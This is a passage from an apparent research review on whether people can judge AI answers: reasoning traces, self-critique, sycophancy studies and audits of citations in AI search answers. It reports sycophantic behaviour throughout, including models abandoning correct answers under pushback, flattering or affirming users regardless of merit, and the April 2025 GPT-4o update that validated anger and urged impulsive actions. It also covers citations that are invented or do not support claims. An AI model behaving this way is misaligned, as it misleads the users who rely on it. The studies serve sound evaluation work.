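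People were most likely to accept wrong answers when they found the trace helpful. The reported rates imply that people who said a trace had helped them understand the answer accepted 89% of right answers and 84% of wrong ones, while those who said it hadn't helped accepted 53% and 22%. People who found two-sided explanations helpful accepted 73% and 45%. People rated helpfulness after judging the answer, so some may have called a trace helpful because they had already accepted its conclusion. Even so, feeling that they understood the answer was a poor reason to believe it.

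R1's trace for one calculus problem shows why self-critique is hard to judge. The model derives a shortcut again to test whether it is always valid, which is a real check on the mathematics. Near the end it writes "But wait" again, this time to decide whether to put the letter A in brackets in its reply. Readers who can follow the derivation can tell the two apart, but others may take both as signs of care.

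### Which flaws readers notice

Researchers can measure what people miss by planting flaws in otherwise sound reasoning. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 people one moral judgment about an image and a short text, with the reasoning behind it. Some of the reasoning was sound. The rest left out a necessary step, contradicted itself or included an invented detail:

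| Reasoning | People who said it contained an error | *d′* |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | – |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 0.75 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.51 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 1.44 |

The *d′* values are calculated from the reported rates, with each "error" verdict on sound reasoning counted as a false alarm. People were about half as sensitive to a missing step as to a contradiction, which is visible in the text. To notice an omission, a reader needs some idea of what should have been there. This matters for self-critique because the most important flaw in a review is often a check that the model didn't make. For example, a model may carefully reconsider its answer about a deadline without mentioning that it hasn't seen the official notice.

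People who missed an error rated their trust in the system at 3.12 out of 7, nearly the same as the 3.23 from people who read sound reasoning. Those who noticed an error rated it at 1.99.

Confident wording made people less likely to report an error. They reported one in 40.5% of cases when the reasoning used phrases such as "without doubt", and in 50.4% when it used words such as "perhaps". Self-reported trust hardly changed. But these averages appear to include cases where the reasoning was sound, so part of the drop could be fewer false alarms.

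The layout of the reasoning matters too, and people don't necessarily prefer the layout that helps them most. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people GPT-5's reasoning in six formats. Some of the reasoning contained one planted error, and participants had to say which step it was in:

| Format | Chose it as their favourite | False alarms on sound reasoning | Found the step with the error |
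|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| A general template, then its application | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |
| Most common of several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Answer with little reasoning | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |

People found the most errors and raised the fewest false alarms with plain steps. More people preferred a plan followed by its execution, but they located far fewer errors with it. The series of smaller problems got the most votes for making errors easy to locate, and it did help people find them, but it also led to the most false alarms. Each percentage is based on a small number of judgments. The formats also came from different prompts, so differences in wording and length may explain part of the result.

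People did much better here than in the study by Palod and colleagues, probably because the problems were easier and each error was in a single identifiable step. Reasoning seems to help most when readers can check the steps themselves, and an R1 trace about an entrance exam is often harder to check.

### Critique that helps people find errors

A reader learns little from an assistant's doubts if it raises them about every answer. In the study by Palod and colleagues, a different model wrote the two-sided explanations after R1 had answered, and it had to give reasons against both right and wrong answers. For the calculus problem, which R1 had solved correctly, the reasons against were mistakes that someone could make but R1 hadn't, such as treating an even function as an odd one. When an answer is wrong, the reasons against it may include the actual mistake. Two-sided explanations may work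 because readers can sometimes tell actual mistakes from merely possible ones, although the experiment didn't test this.

A more specific request can also produce a better review. Park and colleagues had models look for the same planted flaws as people did. When asked a general question about errors, the models found 31% of the missing steps. When the prompt described the possible types of error, they found 79%. In both cases, they raised false alarms on 20% of the sound reasoning. With a prompt aimed specifically at omissions, they found 90% of the missing steps, but false alarms rose to 50%. Detection measured by *d′*, which accounts for both hits and false alarms, was about 0.35 with the general question, 1.65 with the description of error types and 1.28 with the omissions prompt. So a user who asks only "Is anything missing?" may get more objections, but not a better review, than one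 who describes the possible types of error.

Whether to show a trace or a two-sided explanation depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Palod and colleagues found that people who saw traces accepted about seven percentage points more of both the right and the wrong answers. If those rates held for an assistant that is wrong 10% of the time, traces would lead people to accept about 66 more right answers and 7 more wrong ones in every 1,000. Traces would then be the better choice unless accepting a wrong answer was more than about nine times as harmful as rejecting a right one. Accepting a wrong drug dose could easily be that harmful, so the two-sided explanation would be safer there.

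For questions about the world, the most useful self-critique gives the user something to check the answer against. "Let me correct that: it was June 24" doesn't do this. An AI could also invent the correction "I said June 24, but Anthropic's notice gives July 1", but the user can open the notice and check the date.

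## Is a model that does not flatter more reliable?

Sycophancy covers several habits that don't always occur together. A chatbot can praise a question and then correct the user's mistake, or it can accept the mistake without praising the question. Neither habit determines what information the model has. The assistant that politely refused to accept July 1 as the date when access to Anthropic's models returned was wrong. If it had given in, its answer would have been right, but it would have had no better information.

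### One model with four personas

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) used system prompts to give GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, three different personas without changing its weights. The "objective" persona had to judge claims on their merits, stay respectful, and keep its position unless the user offered new evidence or a valid reason. The "soft-sycophantic" persona had to look for reasons the user might be right and disagree only gently. The "hard-sycophantic" persona had to put agreement ahead of accuracy and move towards the user's view when challenged. A baseline version had no persona instructions.

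Each version answered 12,032 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, without any pressure. Each also answered questions from TruthfulQA while a user repeatedly argued for a wrong or alternative answer:

| Persona | Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, no pressure | Accuracy on TruthfulQA after repeated pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.0% | 81.9% |
| Baseline | 54.3% | 59.6% |
| Soft-sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% |
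| Hard-sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% |

The instructions hardly changed the model's knowledge. The objective persona had the lowest score on MMLU-Pro, but by 1.3 points at most. A user who asks a neutral question and accepts the first reply would get about the same accuracy from all four versions. The difference appears when a user keeps arguing for a mistaken view. Milder pressure had a much smaller effect. In a test where the user only questioned the answer, the objective persona made incorrect changes 4.2% of the time and the hard-sycophantic one 15.4%.

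The TruthfulQA test also favours models that hold firm, because the user disputes the model's answer whether or not there is reason to. A model that ignored every objection would keep all its right answers. The objective persona's 81.9% therefore doesn't show whether it would have accepted a good correction.

One persona gave up the most answers, but a different one praised the most. When users said they really liked a piece of work, feedback on it became more positive in 94.7% of non-tied comparisons for the baseline, 90.4% for the hard-sycophantic persona and 65.2% for the objective persona, where 50% would mean no effect. Both sycophantic personas validated users about 94% of the time. But when Naveed and Fain described the same conflict from each side, the hard-sycophantic persona told both parties they were not to blame in 63% of cases, and the soft one did so in 41%.

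### Challenging right and wrong answers alike

Many tests of sycophancy challenge a model's answer and count how often it changes, but this count can be misleading. *FIGS* (2026) points out that SycEval, a well-known test, includes every change in correctness in its overall sycophancy rate, even when the model replaces a wrong answer with a right one. SycEval also misses unwarranted praise if the answer stays correct.

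A more useful test reports separately how many right answers a model abandons and how many wrong ones it repairs. Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, did this with 200 mathematics and reasoning questions and four models that newer ones have since overtaken. After each answer, they replied either "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong!", without giving a reason. The percentages of answers lost and fixed below are calculated from their counts:

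| Model | Right at first | Right answers lost, "Are you sure?" | Wrong answers fixed, "Are you sure?" | Right answers lost, "You are wrong!" | Wrong answers fixed, "You are wrong!" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84.5% | 1% | 23% | 8% | 35% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.5% | 54% | 9% | 23% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.5% | 7% | 14% | 71% | 16% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 36.5% | 8% | 9% | 19% | 14% |

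When asked "Are you sure?", Llama 4 Scout kept its right answers about as reliably as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, but Claude was right nearly twice as often. Llama also failed to fix 91% of its wrong answers. A user who tested both models by questioning their answers would find them about equally steadfast, despite the difference in accuracy.

Whether a model stands by its answers depends heavily on how the user words the challenge. Claude stood by its answers when the user expressed doubt and abandoned most of them when the user said it was wrong, while GPT-5.2 lost more right answers to doubt than to contradiction. A test that used only doubt would therefore rank the two models in the opposite order from a test that used only contradiction. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) criticises existing tests because each one fixes the content of the pushback, the number of turns and whether the user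 names an answer, without checking how much these choices affect the result.

Combining the two kinds of change into one score can hide how often a model abandons right answers. Saadat and Nemzer's "robustness score" is equivalent to the average of a model's accuracy before and after the challenge, so it mostly reflects whether the model was right in the first place. For "Are you sure?", GPT-5.2 scores 50 and Llama 38, even though GPT-5.2 abandoned more than half its right answers and Llama very few.

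Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, found that the result also depends on how much a model can write before it has to settle on an answer. Lee challenged small open models on multiple-choice questions with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When its reply was limited to 96 tokens, Qwen3-4B abandoned 8.4% of its right answers and corrected 12.3% of its wrong ones. Its accuracy fell by 1.3 points, which could be due to chance. With 1,024 tokens, it abandoned 13.6% and corrected 43.2%, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points. If only abandoned answers were counted, the model would look more sycophantic with the longer limit, even though its final answers were more accurate.

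Whether a challenge helps overall depends on the same balance as self-review. Lee uses this balance to calculate a break-even accuracy, and challenges raise accuracy only if the model starts below it. Qwen3-4B with long replies started at 66%, below its break-even point of 76%. OLMo-2 7B, another small model, started at 76.6% on a set of science questions, above its break-even point of 74.2%. Lee estimated that challenges lowered its accuracy by 1.2 points, though with a wide margin of error. The same readiness to reconsider can therefore help on hard questions and do harm on easy ones.

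Some kinds of questions give a model nothing to reconsider when its answer is challenged. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that, for short factual answers, challenges that added no new information made models abandon correct answers but did not lead them to correct wrong ones.

A model may also sound deferential without changing its answer. OLMo-2 7B opened 80% of its replies with a concession such as "You're right" or "I apologize", but it abandoned only 19.7% of its correct answers. A user who read only the first line would think the model gave in far more often than it did.

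Lee also tried to remove the tendency to give in by adjusting Qwen3-4B's activations. One adjustment made the model less likely to change its answers, whether they were right or wrong. The share of right answers it abandoned fell from 6.1% to zero, but the share of wrong answers it corrected also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%, so accuracy didn't change. In this test, the model answered without reasoning first. When it can reason, it may be easier to stop it from abandoning right answers without also stopping it from correcting wrong ones.

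Stubbornness is also a failure, and *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) tests for it directly. In one condition, the model's original answer, the user's unsupported assertion and a supplied document all differ, so the reply shows which one the model follows. It should follow the document. The documents are deliberately counterfactual, so the test measures whether a model responds to evidence rather than whether it knows the truth.

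Outside such tests, a user's objection may be evidence that an answer is wrong. Suppose an assistant is right 80% of the time, and its users object to 10% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, they would object to 8 right ones and 12 wrong ones, so an answer that draws an objection has only a 40% chance of being right. An assistant that never reconsidered would ignore this evidence. When researchers challenge every answer, an objection is not evidence of an error, so these tests may make changing an answer look less sensible than it often is.

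Recent models still differ a lot in firmness. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) gave models students' correct solutions to engineering problems about forces, each with a message from the student insisting that the solution was wrong. The share of solutions that models confirmed ranged from 46.5% for GLM-5.3-Flash to 98.5% for Gemini 4 Argon. Some models rejected correct work on problems they had solved themselves, which a lack of knowledge doesn't easily explain. But a model that approved all student work would get 100% on this part of the test, so the score needs to be read alongside how well the model detects real errors.

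### When a chatbot takes the user's side

Many conversations with chatbots concern matters that have no answer key. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Science, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied advice about personal conflicts. They first measured how often 11 models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, affirmed what users had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people. This figure appears to be in percentage points, because the human rate in one of the comparisons was zero by design. That comparison used 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

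Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four dilemmas and read a reply that either affirmed their actions or agreed with the community's verdict against them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with one of two versions of GPT-4o. According to the preprint of the same article (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), one version was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite.

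Compared with disapproval, a single affirming exchange raised people's ratings of how far they were in the right in the conflict by 25% to 62% and lowered their willingness to apologise or make amends by 10% to 28%. It also raised their trust in the system's capability and dependability (performance trust) by 6% to 8%, their trust in its integrity (moral trust) by 6% to 9%, and their willingness to use it again by 13%.

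In the live chats, neither version had done anything to earn this trust. The instructions had fixed the verdict before the user described the conflict, so the extra trust in the affirming version doesn't reflect better judgment. (In the imagined dilemmas, the disapproving reply at least matched what the community thought.)

Participants often called the affirming version "objective", "fair" or "honest". According to the preprint, people mentioned objectivity about equally often whichever version they had used, so they don't seem to have noticed that one version would have agreed with almost anything. In one of the experiments with imagined dilemmas, affirmation had a stronger effect on people who saw the adviser as more objective.

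How much people said they trusted a reply was a poor guide to how much it influenced them. In the same experiment, people who believed an AI had written a reply trusted it less than people who believed a person had written it, but affirmation swayed both groups about equally. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found a similar split, so a label may lower people's opinion of a flattering chatbot without reducing its influence on them.

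The trust results are hard to interpret mainly because the flattering chatbot was compared with a version that told people they had behaved badly. The gap may partly reflect distrust of the critical version rather than extra trust in the flattering one. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral version, and they found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

### Praise and a shifting stance

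Sun and Wang (2026) varied praise and agreement separately in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*. They had 224 Americans discuss driverless cars with a chatbot based on GPT-4o for about six minutes. The chatbot began with a balanced overview and asked for the user's opinion. One version then took the user's side, telling supporters only about benefits and sceptics only about risks, while another kept presenting both. Each version came in two tones, one full of praise and one neutral and professional.

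Participants then rated the chatbot's authenticity from 1 to 7. A high rating meant that they disagreed with statements such as that it was insincere or was pretending in order to please:

| Tone | Shifted towards the user's view | Kept presenting both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Sun and Wang conclude that a shifting stance lowers trust when it comes with praise and raises trust when the tone is neutral. The evidence is indirect. Tone and stance together affected how authentic the chatbot seemed, and people who found it more authentic trusted it more. The effect on authenticity was small (p = 0.033). Judging by the standard errors, neither the 0.48-point gap between stances with praise nor the 0.38-point gap without it is clearly different from zero. The evidence is clearer that the two gaps run in opposite directions.

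Factors other than authenticity also influenced trust. In both tones, people were less irritated and defensive when the chatbot changed its position to agree with them. Praise made the chatbot seem more like a real social partner. Both of these reactions were associated with higher trust. A flattering chatbot that agrees with everything may therefore lose some trust by seeming fake and gain some by being pleasant.

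The participants' comments help explain the pattern. One man who received both praise and agreement called the chatbot "VERY disingenuous" and compared it to a "yes man", and 26 people who used that version expressed scepticism. Another man used the neutral version that was instructed to shift its stance to match whatever view he gave. He noticed that it agreed with him but didn't think its programming was the reason, writing, "I think I was making good points."

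Lavish praise can make people suspect that a chatbot is trying to please them, so they may discount its agreement. Without the praise, the same agreement can look impartial. If a chatbot plainly agreed with both a supporter and an opponent of driverless cars, each could believe that a neutral source had examined their view and found it sound. People may therefore trust a chatbot more than they should because it doesn't flatter them. A developer who trained a model to stop complimenting users, but not to stop adopting their opinions, would make the problem harder to notice without fixing it.

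One experiment by Cheng and colleagues gives a similar hint. Its 804 participants read replies in either a warm, human-like style or a machine-like one. The reported coefficients imply that affirmation raised moral trust by about 0.6 points on a scale from 0 to 7 in the machine-like style and hardly at all in the warm one. But the style did not reliably affect how much the replies changed people's views of the conflict. People may have trusted the warm flatterer less than the machine-like one and still been swayed by it.

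Sun and Wang also found that 72.9% of people who used the neutral chatbot that shifted its stance kept or strengthened their original view, compared with 57.1% of those who used the neutral chatbot that presented both sides. This result was exploratory, and attitudes did not change significantly overall, so it is only weak evidence that a plain-spoken, sycophantic chatbot entrenches opinions most.

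### Why the studies seem to disagree

Naveed and Fain also tested their four personas with 200 participants, who discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, and rated the chatbot on five-point scales. Average trust was 3.73 for the objective persona and 4.26 for the baseline. The objective persona also received lower ratings for respect and satisfaction than the other three. Neither sycophantic persona scored significantly higher than the baseline on any of these measures. In separate tests, the baseline already agreed with users' stated views 72–80% of the time.

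These participants never saw how the personas did on TruthfulQA, so they weren't knowingly choosing a less accurate assistant. A discussion about the working week also gave them little chance to find out which persona would stick to a correct fact. Naveed and Fain's instructions changed both the personas' tone and how much they agreed with people, so participants may have disliked the way the objective persona disagreed rather than the disagreement itself.

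The studies therefore made quite different comparisons:

| Study | Topic | What the flattering version was compared with | Result for trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Personal conflicts | A version that disapproved of the user | Higher for the flattering version |
| Sun and Wang | Driverless cars | A version that presented both sides | Depended on tone, through perceived authenticity |
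| Naveed and Fain | Policy questions | The same model without a persona | No significant difference; the objective persona scored below the baseline |

*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (Yu and Rau, 2026) suggests how these results might fit together. The study collected about 1,000 valid questionnaires from people who read replies to conflicts at work or in private life. The replies came in five levels, from critical through neutral and mildly supportive to gushing. Trust and perceived competence were low for critical replies, rose for neutral or mildly supportive ones, and fell again as the replies became flattering.

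With a curve of that shape, a study's result depends on which two points it compares. Cheng and colleagues compared affirmation with disapproval, which lies at the low end. The objective persona was probably closer to that end than the baseline was, and Sun and Wang's chatbot that both praised users and shifted its stance was near the opposite end. The fall in trust also varied by topic. It was especially visible for conflicts at work and seemed milder for some personal ones, where people may want support as much as analysis. The curve is still only a plausible explanation, because Yu and Rau also varied tone and agreement together, and their participants read prepared replies rather than talking to a chatbot.

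*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots that had the same tone instructions and differed only in how they responded to people's views. In one study, 391 people discussed a personal situation with either a sycophantic or a neutral version. Those with the sycophantic version reported more emotional support and more certainty about what to do, but they didn't rate its practical advice and new perspectives any higher.

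In another study, 500 people tried unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions of a chatbot, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were more likely than others to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging version were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. So people can prefer an agreeable chatbot without believing that its information is better, and a developer who measures quality by preference will miss the difference.

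### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI made this mistake in an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which millions of people were using. It released the update on April 24 and 25, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

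The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but they can also favour agreeable answers. This and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but the company concluded in its early assessment that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

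OpenAI's usual tests did not reveal the problem. Results were generally good in areas such as mathematics, coding and chat, and users in a small trial of the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. The company decided to release the model because of the users' approval, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

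By Sunday, April 27, early usage and user feedback had shown the company that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Naveed and Fain later found that their personas' scores on neutral questions hardly differed, which fits the model's good evaluation results. A model can become much more sycophantic without doing noticeably worse on questions that don't invite flattery.

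OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and allow concerns about a model's behaviour to block a launch even when user trials look good. Lee's attempt to adjust Qwen3-4B shows that such tests would need to count more than the right answers a model abandons under pressure. Otherwise, a model could pass by never admitting a mistake.

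## Do citations and web search tie an answer to the facts, and do users check?

A link lets readers check an answer against an outside source, which a consistent answer or a plain tone does not. This helps only if the linked page is accurate and supports the sentence beside the link, and if someone opens it.

### Where a search-based answer can break

An assistant with web search writes its answer from pages it has just retrieved. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, are the most widely seen example. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) describes the system behind them as a version of Gemini that works alongside Google's ordinary ranking system. Google intends every claim in an Overview to be traceable to a retrieved page.

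The connection can break at several points. Most of these examples come from EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study of news answers by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC:

- The search finds an unsuitable page. Gemini cited an eBay listing in an answer about Chinese exports.
- The page is wrong. Wikipedia ranked Venezuela above Colombia for biodiversity, although the latest plant counts favour Colombia, as Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne note in *The Decision to Verify* (2026).
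- The answer departs from the page. A union leader had objected to "savage pay cuts", which Perplexity changed to "drastic pay reductions" while keeping the quotation marks.
- The page doesn't support the claim. Perplexity wrote that the German news programme Tagesschau describes Viktor Orbán's rule as authoritarian and illiberal, but the linked article doesn't do so.

AI answers sometimes cite pages that don't exist. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* reports that 3–13% of cited web addresses were invented. A claim can also be true even though the linked page doesn't support it, for example because the model recalled it from its weights, so accuracy and source support need to be measured separately.

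### What the audits counted as an error

Besides the EBU study and the one by Xu and colleagues, two audits from 2026 measured source support on a large scale. Webb (2026), in *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, describes an analysis that the AI company Oumi carried out for the New York Times. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested long research reports by 14 models. The four audits counted different things:

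| Audit | What it examined | What counted as an error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBU | 2,709 answers to news questions | A significant sourcing problem, such as an unsupported claim or no source | 31% of answers |
| Webb | 1,609 AI Overviews on factual questions | A wrong answer, or any claim that the cited extracts don't support | 9% wrong; another 52% right but with an unsupported claim |
| Xu and colleagues | 98,020 claims in AI Overviews on trending searches | A claim that the cited pages contradict or don't address | 11% of claims |
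| Onweller and colleagues | Cited claims in research reports | A claim that the page contradicts, leaves out or leaves uncertain | 23–61% of claims, for leading models |

For the EBU study, 22 public broadcasters put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Journalists rated the answers without knowing which assistant had written them, according to DW (2025). They found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers and a significant problem with accuracy in 20%. The 45% also includes answers with missing context, opinion presented as fact, or poor sourcing.

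Gemini accounts for much of the sourcing figure, with significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 15–24% for the other three assistants. The Finnish broadcaster Yle called some links "ceremonial citations" because they made an answer look well researched without supporting it. The broadcasters had asked the assistants to use the broadcasters' content where possible, and they have an interest in how assistants treat that content. The share of answers to the BBC's questions with significant problems had fallen from 51% in its first study to 37%.

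The two audits of AI Overviews may have reached different results because they used different methods. By Webb's figures, cited sources failed to support 33% of claims in Oumi's audit, three times the share that Xu and colleagues found. Oumi used difficult questions from a test called SimpleQA and compared each claim only with the short extract that the link pointed to. Xu and colleagues used popular searches and compared claims with the full text of the page, so a claim supported two paragraphs below the extract could fail Oumi's test and pass theirs.

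Counting whole overviews also makes the problem look larger than counting individual claims does. The overviews in Oumi's analysis contained about three claims each. If 11% of claims lacked support, spread at random, about 30% of such overviews would contain at least one unsupported claim.

Google objected that SimpleQA has errors in its answer key and doesn't resemble what people search for. Webb replies that each Gemini model's scores on SimpleQA and on Google's corrected version are within about three percentage points of each other. That answers the complaint about errors better than the one about what people search for. Oumi sells tools for building models like the one that judged the claims, and people checked only a small sample of that model's verdicts.

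An unsupported claim is a weak sign that the answer is wrong. Webb's figures imply that about half the claims in wrong overviews lacked support, compared with about a third in correct ones. A reader who checked the links in a wrong overview could therefore find support for many of its claims.

AI answers can also become more accurate while more of them contain unsupported claims. On 158 questions that Oumi could compare before and after Google changed from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, the share of right answers rose from 89% to 94%, which could be due to chance. The share that were right but contained an unsupported claim rose from 37% to 56%, which chance is unlikely to explain. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* gives 37% and 56% as shares of the right answers, but in Webb's account they are shares of all 158. An assistant that cited the article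 and copied its numbers correctly could therefore still mislead the reader.

### Good sources, poor sources and too many sources

A link to a reputable site is little evidence that an answer reports the page correctly. Xu and colleagues found that the sites cited in AI Overviews were, on average, more credible than those on the first page of search results. But a source's credibility was largely unrelated to whether it supported the claims, so better sources alone would not fix the summaries.

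Readers may also mistake a poor source for a good one. NewsGuard, a company that sells reliability labels for news sites, examined 168 answers about elections from seven chatbots. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48.2% cited at least one partisan site that resembled a local newspaper, and only one answer identified such a site as partisan. These figures don't measure how many answers were false.

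Language models may have written some of the pages that AI answers cite. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) cites an audit by Allaham and Diakopoulos in which a detector labelled about 16% of 19,154 cited pages as AI-generated. Detectors make mistakes, and an AI-written page can be accurate, but if it isn't, the citation may only support one model's guess with another's.

More searching doesn't necessarily produce better citations. Onweller and colleagues had models write research reports with links, then used another model to judge whether each page supported the sentence that cited it. All the leading models had working links at least 94% of the time, and more than 80% of their linked pages were on the right topic. Yet the pages supported only 39% of GPT-5 Mini's cited claims and 77% of Claude Opus 4.5's. The newer Claude Opus 4.6 scored 54%. Support fell as the researchers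 allowed more tool calls, such as searches:

| Maximum number of tool calls | Claims supported, GPT-5.4 | Claims supported, Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

Onweller and colleagues suggest that models mix up facts when they have to combine many pages. The scoring method may also explain part of the fall. Each link was scored separately, so a sentence that correctly combined facts from two pages could be marked as unsupported by either one. A link at the end of a passage also counted as the citation for all the uncited sentences before it. In an earlier benchmark, described in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, 78–94% of citations in such reports supported their claims. The fall with more searching is still a reason not to treat a long list of links as a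 sign of care.

### What links do to people's judgement

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested whether links help people tell right answers from wrong ones. They gave 308 American adults much the same task as Chen and colleagues later did, with eight difficult questions and responses from Theta, half of them wrong. Some responses came with a paragraph of explanation, some with three links, some with both and some with neither. The last two columns are calculated from the acceptance rates:

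| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

A negative *d′* means that people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. This happened because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of people in a pilot study had answered correctly, so the wrong answer often seemed more plausible. Explanations mainly made people more willing to accept any answer. Links helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, raising *d′* by 0.48 without an explanation and by 0.27 with one, but *d′* remained close to zero.

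Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked a link, while 45 clicked on all four questions that had links. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked got the question right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who saw links but didn't click and 19.5% when there were no links. People who clicked also did better when Theta was right (81.7% against 74.8%), and they spent about a minute longer on each question.

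Some of this difference may come from more careful people choosing to click more often. People who clicked still accepted 63% of the wrong answers, although the pages were real and mostly accurate. Links also made people more confident in their final answers, including when Theta was wrong. Kim and colleagues didn't test broken or irrelevant links, which might raise confidence without helping anyone find a mistake.

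As in the later experiment, people were more doubtful when an explanation contradicted itself. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did so. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with inconsistent explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The researchers didn't vary consistency separately from the question, so other differences between the questions may have contributed.

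### Who checks, and which checks help

Yazan and colleagues made checking easier and recorded it more closely. They paid 199 people to answer six multiple-choice questions with the help of a chatbot based on GPT-4.1, which answered half of the questions wrong. A button beside the chatbot opened a Google search for the question, and people could also use any other source. A browser extension recorded the pages they opened. The chatbot's tone was either neutral or warm. The warm version used emojis and opened with "Amazing question!", but it gave the same facts as the neutral one.

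Whether people checked an answer depended mostly on the person. Counting only checks on ordinary web pages, not AI tools, 82 people checked all six questions and 63 checked none. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere, but more likely to question the same chatbot further. People were also more likely to open ordinary web pages when they thought a question was hard for a chatbot, but they checked wrong answers no more often than right ones.

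When people did check, they rarely used the links the chatbot cited, which made up only about 1% of the ordinary pages they opened. Many wrote in their comments that they looked for agreement between sources. They could find that through a search without learning whether the chatbot had reported its own source correctly.

People who consulted more AI sources, such as another chatbot or an AI search summary, were more accurate overall. Opening more ordinary web pages made no reliable difference. Yazan and colleagues therefore suggest consulting another AI tool, but their results only weakly support this. People were no more accurate on the questions where they used more AI sources than usual, so those who consult several tools may be more accurate anyway. When the chatbot was wrong, no type of check reliably predicted a right answer. Knowing more about chatbots and AI terminology did, although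 this knowledge didn't make people check more.

Web searches did so little partly because the researchers chose questions on which web pages conflict or are easy to misread. One question was which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The answer is bottlenose dolphins, in 2001, but a 2006 study of elephants became more famous, and many pages call it the first. Someone who checked could easily find a page that confirmed the chatbot's mistake. Checking seemed to help in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, where most linked pages were accurate.

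Warmth didn't change how much people checked. It roughly doubled the odds that they would agree with a wrong answer (p = 0.03), and Yazan and colleagues conclude that it amplifies overreliance. But the estimated effect on agreement with right answers was almost as large (p = 0.057), so warmth may make people more likely to agree whether or not an answer is right. Warmth had no reliable effect on how many questions people got right. Many people refused to install the required tracking extension, so those who stayed may not be typical.

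### False health advice and a button to check it

Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar tested more direct ways of prompting people to check. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports that 477 people tried what they thought was a new AI health assistant. It gave them false information, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer better than chemotherapy. People found the information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational.

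Some participants saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. Others had to click a button to verify the answer before continuing, could click one if they wished, or had no way to verify it. The warning alone did not lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked a verification button. Nearly half of those who could choose whether to click did so.

People who choose to verify may already be more sceptical, so results from the optional button can't show how much the check itself changed their minds. The compulsory button avoids this problem, but McVerry doesn't give separate figures for it. All the advice was false, so lower trust was always an improvement. The experiment can't show whether people using the tool would still accept good advice, or how the tool would work if the system behind it made mistakes.

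### Using AI for news while knowing that it errs

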